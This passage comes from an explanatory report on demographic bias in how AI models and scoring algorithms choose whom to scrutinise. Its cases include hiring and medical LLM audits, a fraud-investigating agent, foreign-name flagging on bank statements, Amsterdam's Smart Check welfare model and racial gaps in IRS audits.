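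This result does not rule out a fairly large bias. For scores, the researchers estimate that a test with 24 profiles and two calls per name has a 98% chance of detecting a shift in one group of 0.8 standard deviations of run-to-run noise, and a 66% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5. For requests, the sample-size formula used earlier for denial rates gives a rough estimate. With 60 calls per group, there would be an 80% chance of detecting a difference if Haiku asked about one group 8.3% of the time and another roughly 27% of the time.

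Detecting the gap in the table, between 8.3% and 16.7%, would take about 240 calls per group. These figures are approximate because the calculation assumes every call is independent and compares only two groups. But they suggest that the experiment would probably miss a real difference even if Haiku asked about Black women twice as often as about white women. Morla and colleagues call the question "unresolved rather than null".

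The two groups of names typical of Black people had the highest rates. Together they drew 18 requests in 120 calls (15%), compared with 21 in 240 (about 9%) for the other four groups. If the calls were independent, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. The difference is even weaker evidence because the comparison was chosen after seeing the rates, but a larger study could test it.

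An earlier version of the paper reported a result for requests that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). The researchers then found that their code had kept only the last call for each profile and group, which discarded two thirds of Haiku's data. Once they included every call, the result was no longer close to significant.

The choice of model made far more difference than the name. Depending on the group, Llama asked for more information in 42% to 50% of its hiring calls and Haiku in 8% to 17%. An employer that switched models could multiply the number of applicants who face extra questions without creating any gap between groups.

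Morla and colleagues found small but reliable group differences in scores in 4 of 34 combinations of model, field and instructions, all in hiring. In each of the four, names typical of white men had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. In one of them, Sonnet advanced 50% of white men and 65% of Black women to an interview, which fails the four-fifths rule. Sonnet and Fable, two of the three models whose scores differed by group, account for three of the four results. Neither had the option to request information, so there is no evidence about their requests.

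The researchers had also predicted that group differences would grow as the instructions called for more deliberation, such as reasoning first or simulating a debate between two reviewers. The differences didn't grow, except for one jump for Llama on loans. Each condition used only a single call to the model, so this is weak evidence about agents that take many steps.

### The order in which agents use tools

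Xu and colleagues studied agents that actually ran their tools. They tested MedRAX, an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with five language models directing it. Its tools included a classifier that names likely conditions, a segmentation tool that outlines parts of the image, a report writer, a visualizer, and a grounding tool that locates a described finding. The first 2,500 questions came from 675 published cases. The researchers built another 2,000 from 400 hospital X-ray studies, balanced by sex and by age (under 60, or 60 and over).

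They compared accuracy, tool order and wording between groups, as described earlier. Their name for the accuracy gap in cases where the agent used a given tool is the tool exposure gap. For tool $A$ and groups $g$ and $g'$, it is

$$\Delta(A) = P(\text{correct} \mid A \text{ used}, g) - P(\text{correct} \mid A \text{ used}, g').$$

The tool transition gap covers the order in which agents use tools, and the reasoning gap covers their written answers, including how highly another language model rates the answers' quality.

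The transition gaps come closest of the three to measuring scrutiny, and they were larger by sex than by age. In both sets of questions, agents were more likely to move on directly from the classifier or the report writer when the patient was female. In the published cases, they showed a similar tendency with younger patients. In the hospital set, they often went back to the classifier after using the visualizer when the patient was male. Together with the repeated grounding calls for older and male patients, this suggests that agents may take more steps for some patients than for others.

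Xu and colleagues present these differences as averages over the five models and don't compare them with a noise floor. Some may therefore be due to chance, especially since a table of transitions contains many numbers.

The study's largest gap was in tool exposure. When agents used the segmentation tool, their accuracy differed between groups by as much as 50 percentage points. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many cases it is based on. If an agent used the tool on only two men and two women, a single wrong answer would produce a 50-point gap. In the hospital set, the largest gaps involved a different tool, the visualizer.

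A tool exposure gap can also appear when the tool works equally well for everyone. Suppose an agent answers 40% of hard questions and 90% of easy ones correctly, whatever the patient's sex. If it uses the segmentation tool on 10 hard questions about men, but on 10 hard and 10 easy questions about women, its accuracy in those cases is 40% for men and 65% for women. This gap comes entirely from the agent's choice of when to use the tool. A tool that works badly on men's X-rays could produce the same gap, so the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

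The accuracy of the agents' final answers also differed between groups. When Qwen3-VL controlled the agent, accuracy on the published cases differed between men and women by 3.2 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.1. Error rates differed between age groups by 20.8 points, with an interval from 8.9 to 33.7. Xu and colleagues report the size of each gap but not its direction. An interval for such a gap stays above zero even if the groups are truly equal, so a lower limit close to zero is not evidence of bias.

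The main weakness is that the patients were not matched pairs. Age and sex affect which diseases are likely, so unlike a name in an insurance claim, they are relevant to a medical diagnosis. An agent that looks harder at an older patient's X-ray may be doing what a good radiologist would do. A matched version could change only the age or sex in the patient's file, but the image often shows the patient's sex, and an agent might investigate further because the file and the image conflict.

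### Medical tests for richer and poorer patients

Stronger evidence of unequal checking comes from language models that recommend tests but don't carry them out. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (Mount Sinai, 2025) describes a study that Mount Sinai researchers published in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, repeating each case with 32 different patient backgrounds while keeping the clinical details the same, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients.

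Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, reported an earlier, smaller version of the study. It used 500 invented cases, each with 23 patient backgrounds and a control version that mentioned none. The models chose one of four levels of testing: no further testing, basic tests such as blood work, basic imaging such as an X-ray, or advanced imaging. Qwen-2-72B's choices averaged 0.22 steps higher for high-income patients than for the control, equivalent to moving 22 of every 100 patients up one step. For the smaller Qwen-2-7B, the difference was 0.09 steps.

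In this earlier version, only four of the nine models showed significant differences in testing. The published study seems to have found a more general pattern. According to a later review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the study's results were consistent across all nine models and remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

In these cases, the harm is likely to come from too little scrutiny, since a low-income patient who goes home without a scan may have an undetected illness. The study shows that a patient's income changed whether the models recommended a scan, even though income has no bearing on what a scan would find. It can't show which group received the better recommendations, because unnecessary scans have drawbacks too.

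Other backgrounds in the study are harder to call irrelevant. GPT-4o's score for recommending a mental health assessment was 73% higher for homeless patients than for the control, and some doctors might consider homelessness a reason to ask about mental health. Qwen-2-72B's score was 36% higher for bisexual patients than for the control, but bisexuality is a less plausible reason to ask.

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that sex, ethnicity, income and insurance status affected the answers of three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. The kind and size of the bias changed with the task. Qwen, for example, suggested transferring uninsured patients more often, and suggested that women had less need for pain medication.

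All these models answered questions about a complete case file, rather than ordering a test, reading the result and deciding whether to order another. The experiments therefore show bias in the first check a model would choose. An agent that acted on those choices would then have different evidence about different patients. The models were also old by late 2026, since Omar and colleagues ran the earlier version in September 2024.

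### Clear and ambiguous cases

A model has more freedom to treat people differently when the facts don't settle what it should do. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented emergency calls. Eleven models read each transcript and gave it one of five priority levels, from no police response to an immediate response by specialists. There were 15 calls, each in two versions and in both English and Mandarin. Each model rated every transcript 30 times, for a total of 19,800 responses.

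Five of the calls varied religion, with one version of each mentioning Islamic dress or a Muslim name. Another five varied race, with one version of each describing the suspect as a Black man. The other versions of these ten calls left out those details. The last five varied gender, with a man in one version and a woman in the same role in the other.

In the six calls about violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation, the description changed the priority by an average of 0.015 levels. The average change was 0.207 levels in the other nine calls, which included reports of a man loitering near a monument and a bag left in a subway station. All 34 changes of half a level or more came from those nine calls.

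The contrast is probably real, but it may be smaller than measured. A five-level scale hides small changes in how a model judges a stabbing, because the call gets the same high priority either way. The averages also count changes in either direction as positive, so random variation raises them, and models probably vary more on ambiguous calls. Yagubyan's agents, described in the previous section, were less consistent on ambiguous tasks even when the task stayed the same. Guey and colleagues reduced this problem by adding the same random greeting to both versions of a call, but they did not measure how much results vary between identical calls.

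Some of the changes were too consistent to be noise. When the man who left the bag appeared to be Muslim, 9 of the 11 models gave the English call a higher priority on average, and the average change across all models was 0.385 levels. But the same kind of cue lowered the priority of the call about the man near the monument. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered it by 1.67 levels in English and 2 levels in Mandarin.

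When a caller reported that a man had followed them home, describing him as Black lowered the English call's priority by 0.22 levels on average, which a simple stereotype would not predict. A real dispatch system that did this would harm the caller, whatever the caller's race. No version described the man as white, so the change could be a response to any physical description rather than to race.

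The size of the bias also depended on the language and the model. Gender changed the priority by 0.154 levels in Mandarin and 0.079 in English, while race changed it by 0.055 in Mandarin and 0.109 in English. DeepSeek V3.2's average change was 0.269 levels, about eight times that of Llama 4 Maverick. An insurer that audits its agent can't assume that the result will hold in another language or with another model.

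Priority levels are final decisions in this experiment, because the models took no other steps, but they resemble flags in that both determine how much attention a case gets. If the same pattern applies to flags and requests, an audit of mostly clear cases would understate unequal scrutiny. That may explain why there was no reliable gap in requests about job applicants. Only 10 of the 24 profiles in that experiment were borderline. Haiku advanced 99.3% of the strong applicants, 50.7% of the borderline ones and 0.2% of the weak ones, so it had little reason to request more information about most of them.

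### Different wording after equal treatment

Two studies found differences in wording between groups that had received the same access or the same decision. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) sent 30 requests for career advice to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, presenting each request as coming from eight kinds of user who differed in age, sex and whether they were born in the US or had immigrated. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might", with younger men than with older women born in the US.

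This evidence is weak. For each model, the researchers made 112 comparisons (28 pairs of identities on four measures) and did not correct for the five or six that would reach the usual significance level by chance. They also collected only one answer to each request and describe their findings as exploratory.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) had five models explain the same decision, fixed in advance, about two people who differed only in a cue to their group, such as a name. Across 400 pairs of explanations, all eight measures of wording differed significantly. However, Veldanda tested whether the size of each difference was above zero. This is true whenever two texts differ at all, so two explanations written for the same person could also pass the test.

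Comparisons that show the direction of a difference are more informative, and only 4 of 25 were significant. Explanations for women were 17 words longer on average than those for men, and explanations for Muslims contained fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians.

Such measurements can be very uncertain. When Qwen3-VL controlled the X-ray agents, the average number of hedging words per answer differed by 5.3 between men and women in the published cases, but the interval around that estimate ran from 0.04 to 14.4.

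These studies don't show whether models reason for longer about some groups than others. Veldanda removed Qwen3's written reasoning before measuring its explanations. Morla and colleagues asked models to reason step by step in one condition, but stored only the decisions and scores. Even if the full reasoning were available, its length would be a poor measure of effort, for the reasons given in the previous section.

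### Equal decisions after unequal scrutiny

To prove directly that equal decisions can hide unequal scrutiny, an experiment would need identical cases, tools that run, a reliable difference in the agent's steps, and no difference in its decisions. Each of the four main experiments lacks at least two of these.

| Experiment | Identical cases? | Did tools run? | Steps | Final results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
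| Hiring, loans and triage | Yes | No | No reliable gap in requests | Small gaps in some hiring scores |
| Chest X-rays | No | Yes | Different order of tools | Different accuracy |
| Emergency medicine | Yes | No | Different tests recommended | Different treatments recommended |
| Police dispatch | Yes | No | None recorded | Different priority levels |

The emergency medicine study could supply more evidence without any new experiment. Its models answered separate questions about urgency, testing and treatment for every version of a case. A researcher could select the cases in which a model assigned the same urgency and treatment to a rich and a poor patient, then count how often it recommended different tests. Measuring the noise floor would require repeated runs with the same patient.

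*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) identified 506 cases in which agents with different demographic personas made different everyday choices, from ordering lunch to caring for a feverish child. In nearly half the scenarios, all the agents in at least one group made the same choice, although each group had 20 distinct personas. This is evidence that a group label can affect an agent's actions in ordinary tasks. But the label described the agent's own persona, so the study didn't test how an agent would investigate someone else.

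The experiments also differ in how explicitly they identify a person's group. The emergency medicine and police studies stated a patient's income or described a suspect as a Black man, and found some large effects. The hiring experiment used only names, and found small differences in scores and no reliable difference in requests. Explicit labels may have a stronger effect than names, but the tasks and models also differed. A claims agent might see both kinds of cue, since a file contains a name and may also state the person's occupation or country of birth.

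The direction of bias also varied. White men had the lowest hiring scores, and a Muslim cue raised the priority of one police call and lowered that of another. An auditor who tests only whether an agent checks a minority group more could therefore miss cases where it checks that group less.

A better experiment would be affordable, at least if it used single calls. Morla and colleagues estimate that a full run of 1,080 calls to Haiku costs about $2.20. They plan to add a working tool to a future version of their test. Testing an agent that takes many steps would cost more per case and require simulated tools.

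## What do fraud and financial checks show?

In one experiment, language models that help with mortgage applications flagged deposits from senders with foreign names far more often than deposits from senders with English names. The experiment did not test whether these flags affected loan decisions. Evidence about people who faced extra checks comes from older scoring models, which banks, welfare offices and tax authorities use to choose whom to investigate.

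### From a score to an investigation

A fraud check usually starts with a scoring model, a statistical program that numerically rates how suspicious each case looks. Cases above a threshold become alerts. A human analyst, or more recently an AI agent, gathers evidence on each alert. Some of those cases end in a refusal, a frozen account or a report to the police.

A system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, shows how much depends on the score. It looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week and that analysts can investigate about 100 of them, which is at most about one in 200.

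The scoring model uses decision trees, not a language model, to combine 280 facts about each customer. A language model then turns the ten facts that affected the score most into a short explanation for the analyst. It can't choose whom to check, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its explanation could affect how closely the analyst checks a customer. In their tests, language models sometimes overstated a fact's effect on the score tenfold.

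Age affected customers' scores more than any other fact about them, and older customers scored as riskier. On average, age raised or lowered the model's odds that a customer was a money mule by a factor of about 3.7. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older people may be more vulnerable to recruitment. If so, age is at least partly relevant. The bank leaves gender and ethnicity out of the model but keeps age and country of domicile.

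Analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts as mules, up from 61% under the bank's previous fixed rules. The 89% is an average over all customers, so the rate could be lower for older ones. The estimate that the model catches 82% of mules comes only from cases that somebody reviewed, so it suffers from the selective labels problem.

### What an investigating agent does

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) tested whether a language-model agent that investigates alerts makes better decisions than the scoring model alone. The data came from PaySim, a simulation of 6.4 million mobile-money transactions, 0.13% of them fraudulent. The agent handled only transactions that scored between 0.2 and 0.8, where the scoring model was unsure.

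The agent, which ran on the older open model Llama 3.3 70B, starts with nothing but a case number. It has four tools for gathering evidence:

- The first returns the details of the transaction.
- The second returns the score and the five facts that contributed most to it.
- The third describes the accounts involved, including how many different accounts have sent money to the recipient.
- The fourth measures how closely the transaction resembles known fraudulent and known legitimate ones.

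The agent has up to eight rounds and must consult at least two of these sources. It then gives a verdict of fraud, not fraud or escalate, with written reasons.

Sharma gave the agent 30 fraudulent and 30 legitimate transactions, and it classified 39 correctly (65.0%). Using the scoring model alone, and counting any score of 0.5 or more as fraud, would have classified 43 correctly (71.7%). The agent and the model disagreed on eight transactions, and the agent was right about two of them. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 29% of the time, so the test doesn't prove that the agent is worse, but it gives an operator no reason to prefer the agent's verdicts.

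In all eight disagreements, the score pointed to fraud and the agent cleared the transaction because it looked more like a known legitimate one. One was a fraudulent cash-out of about 411,567 to an account that had received money from nine different senders. The agent called the score its strongest evidence and said the nine senders could be suspicious, but still cleared the transaction. A reviewer who read only the agent's reasons might well have found them convincing.

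The agent was free to vary its checks, but it called all four tools in the same order in all 60 investigations, so it could not have given one group more checks than another. With an agent like this, inequality would have to come from the scoring model that picks its cases or from how the agent weighs what it finds. Sharma's simulated accounts have no names, ages or nationalities, so the experiment could not compare groups.

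The agent also never chose to escalate, so Sharma wrote a rule for handing cases to a person. It applies when the agent disagrees with the scoring model and the score is fairly decisive (at most 0.35 or at least 0.65). The rule would have escalated 2 of the 60 cases, and the agent was wrong about both. But Sharma devised it after looking at those same 60 cases, and it does nothing when the agent and the scoring model make the same mistake, such as being too suspicious of one group.

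The even mix of fraudulent and legitimate cases also makes fraud checks look more productive than they are. In Sharma's test data, only about 1 in 560 transactions in the uncertain range was fraudulent. An agent working through them would spend nearly all its effort on honest customers, so even a small difference in how it treated groups would affect many innocent people.

### Foreign names on bank statements

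Mortgage lenders read applicants' bank statements to check what applicants say about their money. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models help with this work. Its 47 questions are adapted from questions users asked a loan assistant chatbot already in use. Each comes with invented bank statements covering 60 days and, where needed, a loan application form. To make the statements realistic, the researchers matched them to statistics from 300 real ones.

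The paper calls these systems agents, but the models only read the documents in the prompt and answer. They call no tools and can't ask the applicant anything. The experiment therefore tests one step of an agent's work, where it decides which parts of a file seem to need attention.

Models tended to flag too many items. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall accuracy, scoring 80.8 out of 100, with partial credit for partly correct lists. When asked to list transactions, it included at least one wrong transaction 36.7% of the time and never left out a correct one.

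Toles and colleagues tested whether names affect which deposits a model marks. They inserted a deposit described as "ACH CREDIT" followed by a name, then asked seven models which deposits, if any, could be of foreign origin. ACH is a US network for bank transfers, so only the name in the description suggested another country. The researchers used ten common personal names in each of six languages, and repeated the test with the Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names spelled in Latin letters.

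The models marked 15.7% of the deposits from English names and 74.0% of those from non-English names in their usual script. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 marked the Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names 120 times out of 120. The full results show that a fifth model, Qwen3 32B, also marked all 30 of them. Averaging the seven models' results gives:

| Sender's name | Marked as possibly foreign | Marked when the model used the CRIT filter |
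|---|---|---|
| English | 15.7% | 0% |
| Spanish or French | 46.4% | 0% |
| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, in Latin letters | 52.9% | 3.3% |
| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, in their own script | 92.4% | 55.2% |

(The next part explains the CRIT filter in the last column.)

The transliterated names are probably the fairest test. US bank statements normally print names in Latin letters, so a line of Arabic script might reasonably make a reader wonder where a payment came from. Transliteration removes that clue and cut the rate from 92.4% to 52.9%, still more than three times the rate for English names. The rate fell to 43% for Arabic names and 39% for Hindi names, but only to 77% for Chinese names.

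The models also differed in which names they marked. GPT-5.5 marked no English, Spanish, French or transliterated names, but marked 70% of names in other scripts. Claude marked 40% of English names and all French and transliterated names. A lender that switched between them would change how many deposits look foreign and which applicants those deposits belong to.

Toles and colleagues did not report repeated runs of the same name, so these gaps can't be compared with how much results vary when the name stays the same. Still, random variation can't plausibly explain 120 marks out of 120. The models also made the same mistakes consistently elsewhere in the benchmark. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get a question wrong with a second set of documents when it had got that question wrong with the first set as when it had got it right.

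The test varies the sender's name and keeps the applicant's name the same, so the people most exposed are applicants who receive money from relatives, customers or employers with non-English names. A flag could lead a loan officer to ask such an applicant for proof of where a deposit came from, but Toles and colleagues did not measure these requests, delays or loan decisions. They found that deposits differing only in the sender's name were flagged unequally, and any further burden on applicants is an inference.

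### How the confidence filter changed the gaps

To reduce excessive marking, Toles and colleagues designed a filter called CRIT (Confidence Reflection Inference for Transactions). The model lists every transaction that might be relevant and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 5, based on the number and strength of the assumptions it has to make. A rating of 5 should need no assumptions, and the software deletes everything rated lower. For example, a model has to assume that María García lives abroad to treat a deposit from her as foreign, so it should rate that deposit below 5.

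CRIT cut the average gap between English and non-English personal names from 58.3 to 33.1 percentage points. The table shows that nearly all of the remaining gap comes from names in non-Latin scripts. With CRIT, the models marked none of the Spanish or French personal names and almost none of the transliterated ones.

The average doesn't show that Claude's gap between English and non-English personal names stayed at 58 points. With CRIT, the share it marked fell from 40% to zero for English names and from 98% to 58% for non-English names. Fewer deposits would trigger questions, which helps everyone, but with CRIT every personal name Claude marked was non-English.

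Invented company names produced larger gaps, averaging 64.9 points without CRIT and 49.4 with it. For two models, the gap widened:

| Company names | English, without CRIT | Non-English, without CRIT | English, with CRIT | Non-English, with CRIT | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 90% | 0% | 78% | 70 to 78 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30% | 94% | 0% | 84% | 64 to 84 points |

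Both models marked fewer non-English companies than before, but the gap grew because the filter removed all the marks on English companies and only a few of the marks on non-English ones. Presumably the models had high confidence that companies with foreign names were foreign, so deleting uncertain answers couldn't remove the bias.

CRIT's prompt also includes instructions to think out loud and state assumptions, while the ordinary prompt includes an instruction not to think out loud, so some of the improvement may come from the reasoning rather than the filter. The filter also made some results worse. With CRIT, the share of list questions on which GPT-5.5 left out at least one correct transaction rose from 1.3% to 7.7%, and DeepSeek's overall accuracy fell. The name test contained no deposits known to be foreign, so it can't show how many of those the filter would miss.

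Another test covered informal transfer systems such as hawala, in which brokers move money outside the banks through networks of trust. Criminals sometimes use these systems, but so do many low-income migrant workers. Toles and colleagues inserted payments made through US services such as PayPal, services based mainly outside the US such as Alipay, and four informal systems. They then asked questions unrelated to foreign money and recorded how often the models' answers included the inserted payment.

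Using services based outside the US added only 2.8 points on average. Gemini included informal transfers 23.2 points more often than payments through non-US electronic services, while Claude included them 7.1 points less often. Each model had a few dozen trials, so either difference could be largely chance. Still, six of the seven models included informal transfers more often, and the average difference was about 8 points. Informal transfers may have a real effect, but it is much smaller and less certain than the effect of names.

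### Separating behaviour from group membership

A test that changes only a name can't detect unequal checking caused by differences in how groups use their accounts. International students often have new accounts and receive money from abroad, and both count as warning signs for money laundering. A scoring model might flag many of these students without using their nationality.

Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, propose a way to measure the two effects separately. Let $\hat{Y}$ be 1 if the model flags a transaction and 0 if not. Let $a$ be the country of the sending account, $a'$ a country to compare it with, and $M_a$ the account behaviour that goes with country $a$. The total effect of the country is then

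$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\hat{Y}(a, M_{a'})] - \mathbb{E}[\hat{Y}(a', M_{a'})]}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\hat{Y}(a, M_a)] - \mathbb{E}[\hat{Y}(a, M_{a'})]}_{\text{indirect effect}}.$$

Suppose a bank's model flags 20 of every 10,000 transactions from country $a'$. If an auditor changes only the country on the transactions to $a$, the model flags 24. If the auditor also changes the accounts' behaviour to what is typical of $a$, the model flags 30. The direct effect is the first increase, of 4, and the indirect effect is the further increase of 6. Multerer and colleagues generally treat a substantial direct effect as unfair, but consider an indirect effect potentially acceptable because it comes from behaviour that bears on risk. Matched-pair tests, including the one with names on bank statements, measure only the direct effect.

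The researchers applied the method to about 5 million simulated transactions, of which about 0.1% were suspicious. The simulation had no countries, so the researchers assigned them based on the names of the invented banks and the currencies used. The results are therefore not evidence about real countries. The researchers also gave each account a behaviour score based on how many transactions it made and how much money it moved. Of the three scoring models, one uses decision trees, the other two are neural networks that analyse the web of payments between accounts, and none is a language model.

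The tree model flagged transactions from a typical country about 49% more often than it would have if the sender had been the United States. Nearly all of this effect was indirect: the median direct effect was about −1%, and the median indirect effect was 51%. One of the neural networks used the country much more directly. For transactions labelled as coming from Saudi Arabia, the country's direct effect was an increase of 590%, partly offset by an indirect decrease. In the simulated data, those transactions were suspicious 4.5 times as often as American ones, so the network may have learned a true pattern and still have violated the researchers' standard.

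That network also improved the most with the extra data about country and behaviour. Its detection score, which combines how many suspicious transactions it finds with how many of its flags are correct, rose from 0.20 to 0.42. Multerer and colleagues see a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but a bank does not necessarily have to choose between the two. The other neural network was the most accurate of the three, with a score of 0.58, and depended on the country much less.

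The method shows which route the effect takes, but its main weakness is that somebody has to judge in advance which behaviour is a legitimate reason for suspicion. The tree model looks fair by that judgement even though it flags customers from most countries about 50% more often. If its behaviour score predicts crime poorly, those customers face extra checks for harmless habits.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

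Outsiders rarely see how a scoring model chooses people. The homeowners suing State Farm, for example, based their allegations on a survey of customers. But Amsterdam gave journalists several versions of its welfare model and ran the journalists' tests on real applicants' data.

The model, called Smart Check, was meant to take over from caseworkers the decision of whether to send each welfare application for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to a meeting or visit their homes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article, reports that more than half of such investigations find no wrongdoing. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them.

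Smart Check was a scoring model, not a language model or an agent. It used 15 facts, including whether the applicant had received benefits before, their total assets and how many addresses they had on file. The designers left out age, gender and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third decided on the benefit.

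Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two drawbacks of this data. Caseworkers had chosen the cases, so the model could learn their biases. More than half of the cases also carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

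Lighthouse Reports obtained results for the original model that show how much a verdict on fairness depends on the measure:

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

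The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by every row except the second, which shows it was harder on Dutch applicants because a larger share of its flags on them were mistaken. The robust outcome test described earlier would be inconclusive, because the model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often and those flags were also more often correct.

Amsterdam chose the third measure to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. By that measure, which divides wrongful flags by all applicants, non-Dutch applicants were about 29% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. By the fourth measure, which is closer to checks per innocent person, they were 70% more likely. The third measure shows a smaller difference because only about 40% of non-Dutch applicants in these data needed no investigation, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants, so dividing by all applicants makes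 the burden on innocent non-Dutch applicants look smaller. The city admitted that its staff had to interpret what counted as worth investigating, so the labels were uncertain.

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

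#### Reweighting the training data

The city then tried to remove the bias by reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, explain the standard formula. A case from group $s$ with label $c$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P(s)\,P(c)}{P(s, c)},$$

which is how common that combination would be if group and label were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. Suppose a city has 500 past cases from each of two groups, and investigators found problems in 200 of the Western cases and 300 of the non-Western ones. Western cases with a problem then get a weight of $0.25/0.2 = 1.25$, and non-Western cases with a problem get $0.25/0.3 \approx 0.83$. Cases without a problem get the opposite weights. After weighting, problems are equally common in both groups, so the model has less reason to associate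 facts typical of one group with problems. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in these directions.

This worked on the test data, where Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same share of wrongful flags. But the gap between these two groups in the share of flags that were mistaken grew substantially. Among people who needed no investigation, the gap in wrongful flags between full-time parents and other applicants also grew substantially. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

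Ionescu and colleagues show how reweighting can even out error rates by making the model worse for one group. In 3,000 simulated data sets, it lowered the number of positive predictions for whichever group actually had more positive cases. When that group was a minority, the model missed 6 percentage points more of its true cases. About three quarters of the apparent improvement in fairness came from these extra misses, and overall accuracy barely changed. The simulations concern missed illness, which clearly harms the patient. In a welfare check, a missed error spares someone an investigation but can leave them with a debt to repay if the city later discovers the error.

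#### The live pilot

In 2023 Amsterdam piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, and the Algorithm Register from April to July.) The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more applications than intended, and was barely better than caseworkers at picking the ones that needed investigation.

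Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could have raised. A low threshold doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. Some of that change could be chance, because the pilot was too small to measure such differences precisely. If it had covered 800 men and 800 women and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged. With no real difference between the sexes, a gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time. The applicants may also have differed from those in the earlier data. In either case, passing a fairness test on earlier data did not guarantee that the model would treat new applicants fairly.

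The official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said that an algorithm with so much bias would have been very difficult to justify. Staff had wanted about another 12 months to improve it. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

A council that represents benefit recipients had opposed Smart Check since 2022. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that equal rates for migrants as a whole could still hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular areas. Testing ever smaller groups would require far more than 1,600 applications.

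Unequal scrutiny continued in Amsterdam after the pilot ended. Caseworkers went back to deciding whom to investigate, and in the city's own test they had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the reporters that returning to that process was also a decision, with its own biases.

### Racial gaps in US tax audits

In the United States, the clearest explanation for a racial gap in checks is the goal that the tax authority, the IRS, set for its selection system. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, and it largely automates the selection of low-income workers' returns. Yet Elzayn and colleagues, cited above, estimated that Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers. They examined about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014, and estimated each taxpayer's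 race from their name and neighbourhood.

Much of the gap involves the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low-income workers through the tax system. The IRS audits EITC claimants more often than most other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. But this doesn't fully explain the gap, because Black claimants were still 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. TIME reported in May 2024 that Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but received 43% of the audits.

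Differences in underreported tax don't explain the gap either. Elzayn and colleagues sorted EITC claimants into ten bands by the amount they had underreported, and Black claimants had higher audit rates in every band. To find out why, they simulated other ways of choosing returns to audit, using nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to avoid the selective labels problem.

The simulations suggested that the bias came from what the system was designed to find. The IRS's main programme for auditing EITC claimants looks for overclaimed credits rather than all unpaid tax. For example, one claimant might wrongly claim a child and receive $3,000 too much in credits, while another hides business income, receiving $2,000 in undeserved credits and avoiding $7,000 in other tax. A system that ranks people by overclaimed credits would audit the first before the second, although the second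 costs the government three times as much.

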